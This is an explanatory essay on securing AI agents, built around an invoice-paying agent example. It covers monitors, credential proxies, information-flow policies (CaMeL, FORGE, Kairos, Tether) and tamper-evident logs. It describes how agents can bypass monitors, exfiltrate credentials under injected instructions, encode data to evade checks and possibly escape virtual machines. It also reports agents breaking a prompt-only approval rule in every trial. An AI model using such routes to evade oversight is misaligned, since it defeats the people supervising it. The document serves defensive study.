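The bank acts on any order with valid credentials and cannot tell whether the company's monitor approved it. An agent that holds those credentials can therefore bypass the monitor by using any other route to the bank, or by giving the credentials to an accomplice.

An agent can obtain credentials that nobody meant to give it. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into pasting a prompt into Claude Code. Most of the prompt looked like routine set-up work, but one step was to read the employee's cloud credentials file and send its contents to an outside address. The agent did so in 24 of 25 repetitions. The model's defences work by detecting departures from what the user wants, and here the employee had entered the instruction. Anthropic concluded that only the environment could have prevented the theft, by blocking the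 outgoing request and keeping the file out of the agent's reach.

One remedy is to keep the keys in a proxy outside the agent's environment. The proxy adds them to a payment order only after the monitor has approved the order. Cowork similarly keeps the user's credentials in the host's protected store and gives the virtual machine a token with narrower permissions for that session only. Revoking the token does not affect the user's own credentials.

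Alternatively, the bank can enforce the separation by accepting payment orders only when they carry the monitor's signature. A script, a browser or a compromised tool might still reach the bank's website, but none of them could make a payment. The company would then have the much smaller task of establishing who can use the signing key, instead of tracing every possible connection between the agent and the bank.

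The proxy still has to check the payment itself, not just its destination. If it added the key to every request addressed to the bank, the agent could spend the company's money without having the key.

Keeping the company's keys away from the agent also doesn't protect data, because the agent can send data out using someone else's key, as happened in the Cowork attack. Anthropic responded with another proxy, which allows requests to Anthropic's servers only if they carry the session's own token. This proxy runs inside the virtual machine because the servers can't tell Cowork's requests from other customers' requests. However, an agent that took over the virtual machine's kernel could presumably disable the proxy. So the company still needs to know every route by which data could leave.

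### Declaring the routes

Even payments may have more routes than the furniture maker realises. The agent could use the payment tool, a script, a button in the accounting software, or the bank's website in a browser where the bookkeeper is still logged in. *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) proposes that whoever deploys an agent declare such routes in an inventory with a version number. Each route runs from an entry, such as a button or a command, to a "sink", the component that makes the effect permanent. For payments, the sink is the bank's payment system.

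The routes form a graph, and software can check that no declared path avoids enforcement. Writing *V*(π) for the components on a path π, and *Cut* for the set of enforcement points, the condition is:

*V*(π) ∩ *Cut* ≠ ∅, for every path π from a declared entry to its sink.

Each path must contain at least one enforcement point. If the accounting software's button leads to the bank without passing through one, the check fails and the company learns of the gap before the agent starts work.

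At run time, the system translates a click, a command or a tool call into a common description of its effect, which for a payment includes the recipient and the amount. The policy therefore treats the same payment identically on every route. If the policy allows the payment, the system issues a ticket for that payment on that route, and a component next to the sink repeats the checks just before the payment takes effect. If the accounts department has changed the authorisation in the meantime, the payment fails. If the agent obtains a ticket for the payment tool and then presents it through the browser, the ticket becomes void, because the browser form might fill in different default values. Tickets issued under an old inventory also stop working when engineers add a tool and publish a new version of the inventory.

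Zhu and Wang built a reference version with 12 kinds of effect, five interfaces and 60 routes. They introduced 24 deliberate faults into its coverage, and their checks rejected all 24. They tested a model, not a deployed product. The guarantees also assume that the inventory matches the real system exactly, and the method doesn't discover routes that the inventory omits. As Son's withdrawn figure shows, a claim of "100 percent mediated" is only as reliable as the list of paths it is based on.

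### Will a capable model get out anyway?

Some security researchers doubt that any boundary will hold, because they expect a capable enough agent to find a flaw in whatever confines it. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes an account of a trial with GPT 5.6-Cyber. The account concludes that an off-the-shelf virtual machine is "not enough to contain a modern, cyber-capable AI agent" because it gives the agent too much to attack, since even a virtual display adds exploitable code.

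*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) is OpenAI's account of the July 2026 incident. The incident showed that a service shared by isolated environments is part of their boundary and has to withstand attacks from inside them.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* replies to the sceptics that this boundary was incomplete. A declared inventory would make such a reply testable. If an agent escapes by a route missing from the inventory, the boundary was incomplete, and engineers can add the route to the inventory and put a check on it. If it escapes by breaking a listed component that was supposed to hold, the containment itself failed, which supports the sceptics.

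More capable models make both kinds of escape more likely, since they can search for omissions and flaws for a long time with little effort. So listing a shared service is not enough if the service is full of exploitable flaws. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* acknowledges that a boundary is hard to validate when it depends on large, general-purpose services. It also requires every trusted interface that the model can reach to withstand hostile use, just as a kernel must safely handle any request from a hostile program. This standard is demanding for an ordinary virtual machine with a display, a browser and a package service, but more realistic for the invoice agent, which needs none of them and could work through one narrow channel to the monitor.

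Removing features doesn't help with the channels the agent needs for its work. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who warns that email, chat and shared documents could carry hostile instructions from one separately deployed agent to the next, like a computer worm. The invoice agent must read suppliers' email, some of which may come from agents an attacker has already hijacked. If it copies hostile instructions from one of those emails into a reply to another supplier, no part of the sandbox has failed, and a monitor may detect only an ordinary message.

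The furniture maker can still limit its losses with a checkpoint that doesn't depend on the virtual machine. An agent that broke out and took over the host could submit any payment that the keys stored there permit. But the bank would refuse a €48,000 payment to an unlisted account, as long as the stolen keys can't also change the list of payees or the ceiling.

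## How does the monitor decide, and can its policy be trusted?

When a request reaches the monitor, the verdict can depend on the request itself and on what has already crossed the monitor. Computer scientists call the record of earlier events a trace. If σ is the trace so far and *a* is the action the agent requests next, the simplest monitor is a function δ with two possible verdicts:

δ(σ, *a*) ∈ {release, refuse}

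For the furniture maker, *a* might be a payment of €4,800 to the timber merchant. The trace σ would contain the emails the agent has read, the orders it has looked up and the payments it has made. The policy can use anything in σ or *a*, along with its own data, such as the supplier register.

### Stopping an action or holding it

In 2000 the computer scientist Fred Schneider proved that a monitor that watches a single execution and can only stop it can enforce only safety properties. A safety property is a rule that an execution breaks at a definite moment, after which nothing can repair the breach. More exactly, let *P* be the set of executions that the rule permits. *P* is a safety property if every execution outside *P* has a finite beginning with no continuation in *P*. For example, "Never pay an account outside the register" is a safety property. An execution breaks this rule when such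 a payment goes through, and the monitor can prevent the breach by refusing the payment.

"Eventually pay every approved invoice" is not a safety property, because an agent that hasn't paid could still pay later, so it has never definitely broken the rule. A thirty-day deadline would make the breach definite, but stopping the agent on the thirtieth day wouldn't pay the merchant.

A monitor also can't directly enforce rules about what outsiders can infer. Suppose the furniture maker wants its emails to reveal nothing about the prices it pays other suppliers. Whether an email reveals something depends on what the agent would have written if the prices had been different, and a single trace can't show that. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this limit for the monitor they present in *Tether*. The usual workaround is to enforce a stricter rule, such as refusing every email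 that might draw on the prices.

A monitor can enforce more policies if it can hold an action and release it later. Suppose every payment must have a matching ledger entry, and every entry a matching payment. If a monitor that can only allow or stop actions allows the first request, the agent may never make the second. If it stops the first request, no payment ever goes through. A monitor that can hold the first request waits for the second and then releases both. Monitors that can suppress actions and insert them later are called edit automata. Kairos, a monitor for coding agents, applies this idea with a third verdict, "defer".

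Holding an action works only if the agent can continue without the action's result. For example, it can continue while a payment is pending, but not without a purchase order it has asked to read.

### Rules about calls, history and origin

The simplest rules depend only on the requested call. For example, the rule "Refuse any payment to an account outside the register" gives the same result whatever the agent did earlier. Such rules are easy to read and test, but an agent can sometimes evade them by splitting an action. If the limit is €5,000 per payment, it could still pay €48,000 in ten instalments.

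The company's limit on the amount outstanding prevents this, because it is a rule over history. If *A*(*o*) is the amount approved on order *o*, and *p*(σ, *o*) is the total already paid against it, the monitor releases a payment of *m* only if

*p*(σ, *o*) + *m* ≤ *A*(*o*).

Many history rules require an earlier approval, and the protection they give depends on exactly what the person approves. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) compares two versions of such a rule for an agent that answers email. In the first, an approval lets the next message through, whatever it contains. A hidden instruction can then make the agent send a message containing private data first, which uses up the approval, so the monitor blocks the reply the user actually approved. In the second, the approval covers only the exact text, so the monitor refuses the injected message unless its text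 is identical. The furniture maker's bookkeeper should therefore approve a specific account and amount rather than "the next payment".

Palumbo and colleagues tested an approval rule on MALADE, in which five agents search US drug-label data for links between drugs and health outcomes. In each session, an agent had to get a supervisor's approval before querying the data. When the rule was enforced only through prompts, the agents broke it in all 15 trials and made 40 unauthorised queries. With FORGE, the researchers' rule-based monitor, they complied in all 15. The agents reached the correct answer in every trial, with or without the monitor. When FORGE blocked a query, it returned the reason, so the agent could ask for approval and try again. This raised the average running time from 59 to 67 seconds.

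Other rules concern where data came from. The furniture maker might refuse any email to a supplier whose text may derive from another supplier's prices. To apply this rule, the monitor attaches labels to data as it enters the system. A confidentiality label records who may see the data, and an integrity label records whether its source is trustworthy. When the system combines several inputs *x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>n</sub> into an output *y*, the output takes the most restrictive label of each kind:

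confidentiality(*y*) = max confidentiality(*x*<sub>i</sub>)

integrity(*y*) = min integrity(*x*<sub>i</sub>)

The monitor can then refuse to send the timber merchant's prices to a rival, even if the agent has first copied them through three files.

Palumbo and colleagues also tested label rules. They asked an agent to summarise an outside document containing a hidden instruction, disguised as a compliance audit, to hand over top-secret merger plans. With only a prompt against leaking data, the agent sent the plans to the attacker in all five trials. With FORGE, it never sent them, and it still completed a harmless version of the task every time. Five trials of one attack on a small model show that the rules work as designed, but not how well they would withstand an attacker trying to get around them.

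### Why labels spread

In an ordinary program, software can follow a value from one variable to the next, but a language model processes everything in its context together, and nobody can reliably determine which inputs shaped a given word of the output. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists separating these information flows as an open problem. Until someone solves it, the only safe assumption is that every output depends on every input.

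Under this assumption, everything the invoice agent writes counts as untrusted once it has read one supplier's email, and also as confidential once it has looked up one purchase order. If the policy forbids acting on untrusted text and sending out confidential text, the monitor will block every payment and every reply, including those the bookkeeper asked for. The labels also pass into any file the agent writes, and from there to any later session that reads the file.

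Dongol proves that an extreme version of this restriction stops leaks. When the agent first reads untrusted text, the monitor permanently withdraws every tool that an injected instruction could call. An attacker who sees the agent's messages, but not their timing, learns nothing that the task itself wouldn't have revealed. The proof covers agents that follow a plan fixed in advance, and it assumes that each injected instruction triggers a single call, on a schedule that doesn't depend on the secrets. The invoice agent couldn't work under this restriction, because it has to read an invoice before paying it.

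Much of the later work on this problem started from CaMeL, a 2025 system by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues. CaMeL fixes the agent's steps before any untrusted text arrives. In the furniture maker's case, one model would see only the bookkeeper's request and write a short program that reads today's invoices, extracts the account, amount and order number, looks up the order, and pays. A second model, which has no tools, would read the emails and fill in the values. An interpreter would run the program, track where each value came from and check the policy before each call. A hidden instruction could corrupt a value but couldn't add a step. Because the program handles values separately, the label on an email wouldn't spread to everything else.

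But many tasks don't fit a plan written in advance. Hempel and colleagues ran CaMeL on AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark with 97 tasks in simulated banking, Slack, travel and office applications. Attacks succeeded in 0.2 percent of cases, but when nobody was attacking, the agent completed 38.0 percent of the tasks, compared with 82.7 percent without a defense. The completion figure may understate what CaMeL can do in practice, because Hempel and colleagues were comparing CaMeL with their own system and had no user available to approve blocked actions.

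Later systems have tried to control labels without fixing the whole plan. FIDES, also from 2025, tracks labels inside the agent's planner and can hide untrusted results from the model. Palumbo and colleagues implemented its policy in FORGE and compared it with one of their own, which checks individual values. Their policy asks whether the user requested this effect and whether its destination comes from an acceptable source. It can therefore permit an action even after the agent has read untrusted text. They ran both on AgentDojo, with every configuration also repeating the user's request to the model after each batch of tool results:

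| Added defence | Attack success | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| List of permitted tools, chosen by a language model | 3.1% | 73.4% |
| FORGE with the FIDES policy | 0.6% | 33.2% |
| FORGE with the policy on individual values | 0.9% | 62.5% |

Checking individual values almost doubled the work completed, with roughly the same level of security, but the share of work completed was still about 21 percentage points lower than with no added defence. The simple list of tools allowed more work but let through over three times as many attacks. A company with little at stake might reasonably accept that trade-off.

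### What a proof covers

A policy with many rules can contain mistakes that no test triggers. Tether addresses this by letting its users prove statements about a policy. Tether runs each of an agent's shell commands in a disposable layer over the file system, records the command's system calls and translates them into 11 kinds of abstract action, such as read, copy and upload. A policy engine checks these actions, and if it approves them, Tether keeps the file changes. A proxy holds network requests until they are separately approved or denied.

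In an example from Sistla and colleagues, an agent uploads a harmless report, copies the company's confidential inventory into the report, and runs the same upload command again. Tether allows the first upload and refuses the second, because copying the inventory also gave the report the inventory's label. A rule based only on the command couldn't distinguish the two uploads.

The policy engine is written in Lean 4, a programming language in which a small trusted checker can verify proofs about programs. Sistla and colleagues proved several properties of every policy written for the engine, including that adding a permissive rule can't override an existing refusal and that the order of the rules doesn't matter. They also proved seven statements about the 24-rule policy used in their tests. One is that data labelled secret never enters the agent's context, provided none was there at the start.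 These proofs cover sequences of actions of any length, which testing can't do.

But the proofs cover abstract actions, and the monitor must first translate each command into those actions. If the translation misses a copy, the report keeps its public label and the inventory leaves the company, even though every theorem still holds. Sistla and colleagues therefore tested the translation with randomly generated file operations and with an agent instructed to evade the monitor. In the agent test, which covered ten tasks, the attack success rate fell from 40 percent to zero over three versions of the software. One gap they closed involved hard links, which give a file a second name. As with Anderson's tiger teams, a failed attack doesn't show that no gaps remain.

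On recorded runs of coding agents, Tether blocked all 344 attacks within its scope and wrongly blocked 74 of 1,590 harmless runs. Seventeen of these false alarms came from the spread of labels. When an agent searched the whole disk with `grep`, the command opened secret files, so Tether had to treat the agent as having read them.

The perfect score on attacks covers only runs "within scope", meaning those in which Tether could trace and model every action. This excluded runs with background processes or database queries. A stricter policy could block those operations outright, but it couldn't detect malicious code in a file the agent was allowed to edit. Sistla and colleagues estimate that 28.2 percent of the trajectories in one benchmark and 22.1 percent in the other require such judgements about content. They also used a language model to refine the policy against benchmark traces, so the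 result doesn't measure how well the policy would handle attacks unknown when it was written.

### Deciding after more evidence

Sometimes the trace doesn't yet contain the evidence needed to decide a case. Hempel and colleagues give the example of an agent setting up a software project that reads a guide with instructions to install a hook, a script that runs whenever someone commits a new version of the code. Trustworthy guides recommend hooks too, so refusing every hook would break legitimate work, but releasing this one may leave a malicious script in the project.

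Kairos can wait. Its policy gives one of three verdicts on each effect:

- Refuse, if an explicit rule forbids the effect.
- Release, if the values that steer the effect come from trusted sources and the data it carries may go to its destination.
- Defer, in every other case.

The values that steer an effect include its recipient, its destination and the command it runs. The body of an email need not come from a trusted source, because a summary of a stranger's message has to contain the stranger's words. For the invoice agent, the policy would release a payment if the agent got the account number from the supplier register, and defer it if the number appeared only in an email.

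Kairos recognises such values by comparing text, ignoring case and spaces. The labels don't spread, so a suspicious email in the agent's context doesn't make a number from the register suspicious. But the comparison is crude, and if the agent reformats a legitimate value, the match fails and Kairos defers the effect. An attacker's value also passes if it is identical to a trusted one.

Deferred file changes go into a separate layer that only the agent can see, and the real folder doesn't change. A proxy holds a network request that would alter something elsewhere and gives the agent a stand-in reply. Kairos decides immediately on requests to fetch information, because the agent needs the real answer. Whatever the agent does after a deferral may depend on provisional files and replies, so Kairos groups the later effects with the deferred one and must settle the group before any of it becomes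 visible outside.

In the example, the agent installs the hook in its private layer and keeps working. When the agent commits code, the hook runs and tries to send the user's private key to an outsider. The policy blocks that request. The attempt is evidence that the hook is malicious, so Kairos discards the hook before it reaches the real project. Kairos can't erase the event from the agent's context, so it sends a notice that the installation didn't take place.

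A language model or person, which Hempel and colleagues call the decision oracle, settles deferred effects. It sees the policy, the user's task, the origin of the effects' values and the events that led to the effects. It can't override a refusal by the policy, and if it fails or gives an unreadable answer, Kairos refuses the effect.

All this adds little delay, about 1.9 milliseconds per file operation and 1.2 milliseconds per network request. Calls to the oracle increased token use by 17.7 percent in harmless runs and 33.6 percent under attack. A more serious limitation is that the prototype can keep only one group of provisional effects open at a time, so a new effect that needs to be held forces a decision on the earlier group, perhaps before the useful evidence has appeared.

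Hempel and colleagues tested Kairos on AgentDojo with GPT-4.1 as both agent and oracle. The strict variant of Kairos refuses everything the full version would defer. Progent, another defence in the comparison, uses a language model to derive rules about tool calls from the user's task.

| Defence | Attack success | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
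| None | 47.0% | 82.7% | 59.8% |
| Progent | 11.5% | 78.2% | 57.6% |
| CaMeL | 0.2% | 38.0% | 40.7% |
| Kairos, strict | no measurable difference from Kairos | 42.7% | 34.7% |
| Kairos | 2.7% | 85.1% | 69.5% |

The most informative comparison, with the strict variant, shows that the rules provide almost all of the security and that the oracle allows work that strict rules would block. In harmless runs, the policy released 83 percent of effects by itself, and the oracle released all but one of the effects it decided.

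The gap between 82.7 and 85.1 percent is too small to show that Kairos makes agents better at their tasks. It amounts to two or three tasks out of 97, and each configuration ran only once. When Palumbo and colleagues ran an undefended agent through AgentDojo five times, its completion rate had a standard deviation of about two percentage points. The benchmark's tools were also simulated, so the experiment tested how Kairos decides but not the security of its virtual machine. The delays came from separate measurements.

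The 2.7 percent figure is an average over a fixed set of attacks, so it is not an upper limit on what a determined attacker could achieve. The successful attacks were all in the Slack or travel tasks, with none in the banking or office tasks. On AutoDojo, a benchmark in which a language model rewrote each injection over six rounds to get past the defence, attacks on Kairos succeeded in 8.8 percent of cases, compared with 52.4 percent without a defence. That attacker could observe only whether an attack had worked, so Hempel and colleagues treat 8.8 percent as a lower bound.

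Holding effects can also disrupt an agent's work. On AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks, agents with Kairos completed 37.1 percent of tasks under attack, compared with a published figure of 55.5 percent for undefended agents. Most of the loss came from tasks where later steps depended on effects that Kairos was still holding.

Another gap is that Hempel and colleagues assume in their threat model that the agent doesn't deliberately disguise values. An attacker could tell the agent to encode the customer list before sending it, and the text comparison would then miss the confidential data. Kairos would still defer a request to an unfamiliar address, but it could release the encoded list to an address the policy already approves. The attack on Cowork also sent files to an approved address.

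### Language models as judges

A language model can judge cases that no written rule covers, but it has to read text that an attacker may have written. Most attacks that still get past a model used as a judge probably exploit this. On AutoDojo, the successful attacks on Kairos targeted tasks that authorized the agent to follow a document's instructions. If the bookkeeper writes "do what this supplier's letter asks", the judge may treat every instruction in the letter as the bookkeeper's own.

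Sistla and colleagues compared Tether with an open-source implementation of Claude Code's auto mode, whose classifier reviews each command before it runs. On the same recorded runs, the classifier caught 315 of the 344 attacks and blocked 155 of the 1,590 harmless runs. When they gave it the text of Tether's policy, it blocked only 55 harmless runs, fewer than Tether's 74, but caught only 307 attacks. It missed attacks hidden inside scripts and could reach different verdicts on the same run. The comparison favours Tether because it includes only cases that Tether can model. Tether's rules don't cover malicious changes to permitted files, for example, which a classifier might catch.

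Companies shouldn't treat rules and judges as substitutes. The risk a judge adds depends on which mistakes it can make. If it can only refuse actions the rules allow, it may block useful work but adds no security risk. Letting a judge release actions the rules leave open does add risk, but without one, strict Kairos completed only half as many tasks.

The furniture maker's policy should explicitly refuse payments to unregistered accounts, and no judge should be able to override that refusal. A judge could reasonably decide whether the agent may answer a supplier's unusual question. The policies in the AgentDojo tests contained no explicit refusals because Hempel and colleagues didn't want to build in knowledge of the attacks, but a company has no reason to avoid doing so.

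### Language models as authors of policy

A language model can also write the rules. If it writes them before deployment, this is safer than having it judge actions, because it does not need to read anything an attacker has written and people can examine the rules. It also saves labour. Sistla and colleagues note that the security community took about five years to develop practical policies for SELinux, an access-control system for Linux.

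Palumbo and colleagues use a language model to translate written instructions into FORGE's formal rules, but they warn that the translation is not guaranteed to be correct. The model may omit a clause, invent a rule or misstate a condition. They therefore check that every requirement has a rule and that every rule comes from a requirement. Software can also search for contradictions and redundant rules.

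Other systems generate a new policy for each task while the agent is running. This can give the agent narrower permissions than any general policy would, but nobody reviews the rules before they take effect, which is why FORGE rejects this approach. A policy generated for one task can also fail when the task changes direction. In published results for AgentDyn, an agent with Progent completed only 6.7 percent of the open-ended tasks even without an attack.

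*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls for formal verification of generated policies, and Tether is an example. A language model proposed and revised the rules, and each version had to satisfy the seven statements in Lean. To check whether the policy is right, a person can read those statements instead of 24 rules. But someone still has to choose the statements, and a proof won't reveal a missing one, such as when the furniture maker forgets that one supplier's prices must be kept confidential from another.

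### What the author meant

Even a policy with no technical errors may fail to express what its author wanted. Dongol (2026), in *Relativising Integrity and Robustness*, tries to avoid writing a policy by comparing an agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan but never obeys instructions in untrusted text. An attack counts as a violation if it makes the agent produce behaviour that the reference agent could never produce for the same task.

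Suppose a user asks the agent to "pay the invoice in Bob's latest email". If a hidden instruction makes the agent also pay £1,000 to someone called Mallory, the test detects a violation, because the reference agent makes only one payment. But if the hidden instruction instead changes the payee from Bob to Mallory, the test detects no violation, because the reference agent would also have paid Mallory if the attacker had put her name on the invoice.

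According to Dongol, the weakness is in the plan and has to be fixed there. The user presumably meant "pay Bob what we owe him", but the plan was to pay whoever the invoice named. A monitor that enforced this plan perfectly would allow the payment to Mallory. The furniture maker's supplier register would stop that payment, unless Mallory was also a supplier with an unpaid order.

The company can look for such gaps by running a draft policy over last year's payments and asking the accounts department about each refusal. This will find many of the rules that are too strict. It will find a rule that is too loose only if last year's records include a payment that exploited it and someone recognises that payment as wrong.

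## What does a tamper-evident log prove?

The furniture maker's monitor can write a line to a file each time it releases or refuses a payment. If the timber merchant complains that nobody paid the January invoice, the company can point to the line that records the payment. But the merchant has little reason to believe it, because anyone at the company who can edit the file could have added that line after the complaint. A tamper-evident log lets others detect such an edit, but only if they can check the log against something outside the company's control.

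### Chaining the entries

These logs use a cryptographic hash function, which turns data of any length into a short fingerprint called a hash. The same data always gives the same hash, and in practice nobody can find two different pieces of data with the same hash. SHA-256, the function most of these tools use, produces 256-bit (32-byte) hashes. Hash functions don't stay secure forever. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019), an essay on how to build such logs, notes that researchers broke the older SHA-1 in 2017.

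A hash chain computes each entry's hash from the entry itself and the hash before it:

*h*<sub>i</sub> = H(*h*<sub>i−1</sub> || entry<sub>i</sub>)

H is the hash function, and || joins two pieces of data end to end. The first entry has no predecessor, so designers choose a fixed starting value *h*<sub>0</sub>. *halo-record*, an open-source logging tool for agents, uses 64 zeros, and the prototype in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the word "GENESIS".

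Suppose the invoice agent's log has three entries. The hashes below are invented and shortened to four characters:

| *i* | Entry | Stored hash | Hash recomputed after an edit to entry 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the merchant's invoice for €4,800 | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | Looked up the order, approved amount €4,800 | b904 | 3fa2 |
| 3 | Released a payment of €4,800 to the merchant | 52d8 | e67b |

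A clerk changes the approved amount in entry 2 to €5,800. Anyone who recomputes the chain now gets 3fa2 for that entry, but the file contains b904. The clerk can replace b904 with 3fa2, but then entry 3 fails the check, because the monitor computed that entry's hash from b904. To hide the edit, the clerk has to replace every hash from entry 2 to the end of the file.

This is easy because the formula is public and needs no secret. *AuditWeave* (2026), a logging library, adds about 44,600 chained entries per second on one processor core. At that rate, the clerk could rebuild a chain of a million entries in under half a minute. The clerk could also just delete entry 3, since the first two entries still form a valid chain.

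Without an outside reference, a hash chain held only by its owner exposes only accidents and careless edits, because the owner can change the entries and recompute the hashes. The documentation of halo-record claims that such a chain proves that nobody edited or reordered the entries, though not that the entries are all there. When the tool's developer, Brian Kuan, announced it on the forum Hacker News in *Show HN* (2026), readers objected that an owner who can delete entries can edit or reorder them in the same way. Kuan replied that published checkpoints provide the outside reference.

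### Signing the entries

A digital signature makes a chain harder to rebuild. The signer keeps a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the private key produced the signature and that nobody has changed the signed data since. If the monitor signs every hash, the clerk can still edit entry 2 and recompute the chain but can't produce the new signatures.

This works only if the agent doesn't have the private key. Otherwise, a hidden instruction could lead the agent to sign an invented entry. *Verifiability-First Agents* (Gupta, 2025) gives the key to a separate service, which signs a receipt for each tool call. The receipt contains the time and the hashes of the call's arguments and result. People who can edit the log must not have the key either, so the furniture maker could keep it with the monitor, on a machine that the accounts department doesn't administer.

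The merchant still has no reason to be satisfied, because the company controls the monitor and can have it sign anything. *Notarized Agents* (2026) describes existing receipt schemes with this weakness. In one, the agent platform signs the receipts. In another, the agent holds no keys, but the proxy that signs the receipts belongs to the operator. Such signatures protect an operator from its own staff and from intruders, but don't protect anyone from the operator. *Notarized Agents* proposes that the recipient of the action sign instead, which for a payment would be the bank.

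An intruder who takes over the monitor's machine can use the key to re-sign old entries too. The monitor can limit this by changing its key often and destroying the old one, so that someone who breaks in on Tuesday can't re-sign Monday's entries. But nothing protects the entries written after the break-in. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) accept this limit in *Agent Flight Recorder*, as Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey set it out in 1999. Their log preserves the history before a full compromise, but readers shouldn't trust later entries.

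Signatures also don't protect the end of the log. If someone deletes the last fifty signed entries, all the remaining signatures are still valid.

### Giving checkpoints to a witness

A checkpoint records the number of entries in the log and the latest hash at one moment. A witness is a party outside the operator's control that keeps checkpoints. Suppose the furniture maker sends a checkpoint to its outside accountant every evening, and Friday's is "3 entries, 52d8". If the clerk rebuilds the chain over the weekend, its third hash becomes e67b. If the clerk deletes the payment, only two entries remain. In both cases the file no longer matches Friday's checkpoint, and the accountant can detect this without reading any invoices.

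A checkpoint protects only the entries before it, so the operator can freely rewrite newer entries until the next checkpoint. If an agent produces one event per second and the operator makes a checkpoint every 100 events, up to 100 seconds of history can be rewritten at any time. The operator might also delay a checkpoint on purpose, so someone has to notice when one is late.

More frequent checkpoints cost more if the witness charges for them. Bindschaedler and colleagues use a public blockchain as the witness, meaning a ledger that many independent computers maintain. They estimate that checkpointing 100,000 events, once every 100 events, would cost $6,885 on Ethereum itself but $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. They measured the computation on a test network and assumed the prices. They say a blockchain is worth using mainly when the parties to a dispute haven't agreed on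 a witness beforehand. The furniture maker and the merchant could agree on the accountant in advance, so they would have little need for a blockchain.

A witness is useful only to people who trust it. Help Net Security's *Halo-record* points out that a witness run by a vendor proves nothing to the vendor's customers. Kuan plans to fund halo-record by selling a hosted witness service, but one reader of his announcement complained that no well-known organisation was offering to be a witness. Customers can also keep the checkpoints themselves, and Kuan expects them to demand this before they sign a contract. A customer who is due a checkpoint every evening will notice when none arrives.

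### One log, two histories

A dishonest company might keep two logs. It shows the merchant one in which the agent paid the January invoice, and the tax inspector another in which the money went somewhere else. Each log is a valid chain and matches every checkpoint its reader has received, so neither reader can detect the deception alone.

The merchant and the inspector can detect this by comparing checkpoints. If their checkpoints for 3,000 entries have different hashes, the company has shown them different histories. If the company signed both, it can't disown either without claiming that someone stole its key. Readers can pass checkpoints among themselves, which engineers call gossip, or the company can publish them in a place that everyone reads.

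The company must also maintain the false history it showed the merchant for as long as the merchant keeps checking. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* explains that a reader who remembers one checkpoint will reject any later log that doesn't extend it. A single comparison with another reader exposes the false history.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested this by splitting a log at ten points. Their software detected all ten splits with an outside checkpoint and none without one. They also edited and deleted entries at ten positions. The hash chain alone exposed nine of each, missing the changes to the last entry because no later entry contained its hash.

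Comparing checkpoints is harder when the logs have different lengths. Suppose the merchant's checkpoint covers 3,000 entries and the inspector's covers 5,000. With a hash chain, someone has to recompute the 2,000 hashes in between, which requires reading 2,000 of the company's private records.

### Merkle trees

A Merkle tree makes it possible to check a log without reading all of it. It hashes each entry, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash, the root, remains. The root depends on every entry, so it can replace the latest chain hash in a checkpoint.

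Suppose the invoice agent's log gains a fourth entry, an email telling the merchant about the payment. Writing *L*<sub>i</sub> for the hash of entry *i*, the tree is:

*N*<sub>12</sub> = H(*L*<sub>1</sub> || *L*<sub>2</sub>)

*N*<sub>34</sub> = H(*L*<sub>3</sub> || *L*<sub>4</sub>)

*R*<sub>4</sub> = H(*N*<sub>12</sub> || *N*<sub>34</sub>)

The accountant has the root *R*<sub>4</sub>, and the company wants to show the merchant that entry 3, the payment, is in the log. It sends the merchant entry 3 and an inclusion proof, which consists of two hashes, *L*<sub>4</sub> and *N*<sub>12</sub>. The merchant hashes entry 3 to get *L*<sub>3</sub>, combines it with *L*<sub>4</sub> to get *N*<sub>34</sub>, combines that with *N*<sub>12</sub>, and compares the result with the accountant's root. If they match, entry 3 is in the log that the accountant's checkpoint covers. The merchant can check this without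 reading the other three entries.

Each time the log doubles in size, the proof grows by one hash. A log of 2<sup>20</sup> (1,048,576) entries needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. With a hash chain, the merchant would have to process every entry after the payment, an average of about half a million for a randomly chosen entry.

A consistency proof shows that a newer log begins with everything in an older one. Suppose the log has grown to eight entries by Monday, with root *R*<sub>8</sub>. The root of a tree with eight entries combines the root of the first four with the root of the last four:

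*R*<sub>8</sub> = H(*R*<sub>4</sub> || *N*<sub>5–8</sub>)

The accountant already has *R*<sub>4</sub>, so the company sends *R*<sub>8</sub> and *N*<sub>5–8</sub>, and the accountant checks the equation. If the company had changed entry 2 over the weekend, it could pass this check only by breaking the hash function. The proof takes a few more hashes for less convenient log sizes. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* works through an example in which the log grows from 7 to 13 entries and the proof takes six hashes. Its general method needs at most three times as many hashes as the base-2 logarithm of the log's size, so a log of 2<sup>20</sup> entries needs at most 60 hashes, or 1,920 bytes.

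The merchant and the inspector can now compare their checkpoints, for 3,000 and 5,000 entries, by asking the company for a consistency proof between the two checkpoints. If the company has shown them different histories, it can't produce one.

### From system logs to web certificates

*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) presents a Merkle tree design for tamper-evident logs. Crosby and Wallach assumed that the machine keeping the log might be dishonest from the start, while many earlier designs relied on it being honest until an attacker took it over. The machine therefore had to keep proving to outside auditors, at least one of whom was assumed to be honest, that it was behaving correctly. In a log of 80 million events, their prototype could prove that a randomly chosen event was present with about 3 kilobytes of data, whereas a hash chain might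 need 800 megabytes. The prototype recorded 1,750 events per second on one processor core, or 10,500 if another machine computed the signatures.

They also insisted that a log is tamper-evident only if somebody audits it. If the company knows that nobody will ever check a particular checkpoint, it can safely falsify the entries that checkpoint covers. Auditors can check a random sample, however, because they will eventually catch a company that tampers regularly. If they check one checkpoint in twenty, a company that falsifies fifty has only about an 8 percent chance of escaping detection.

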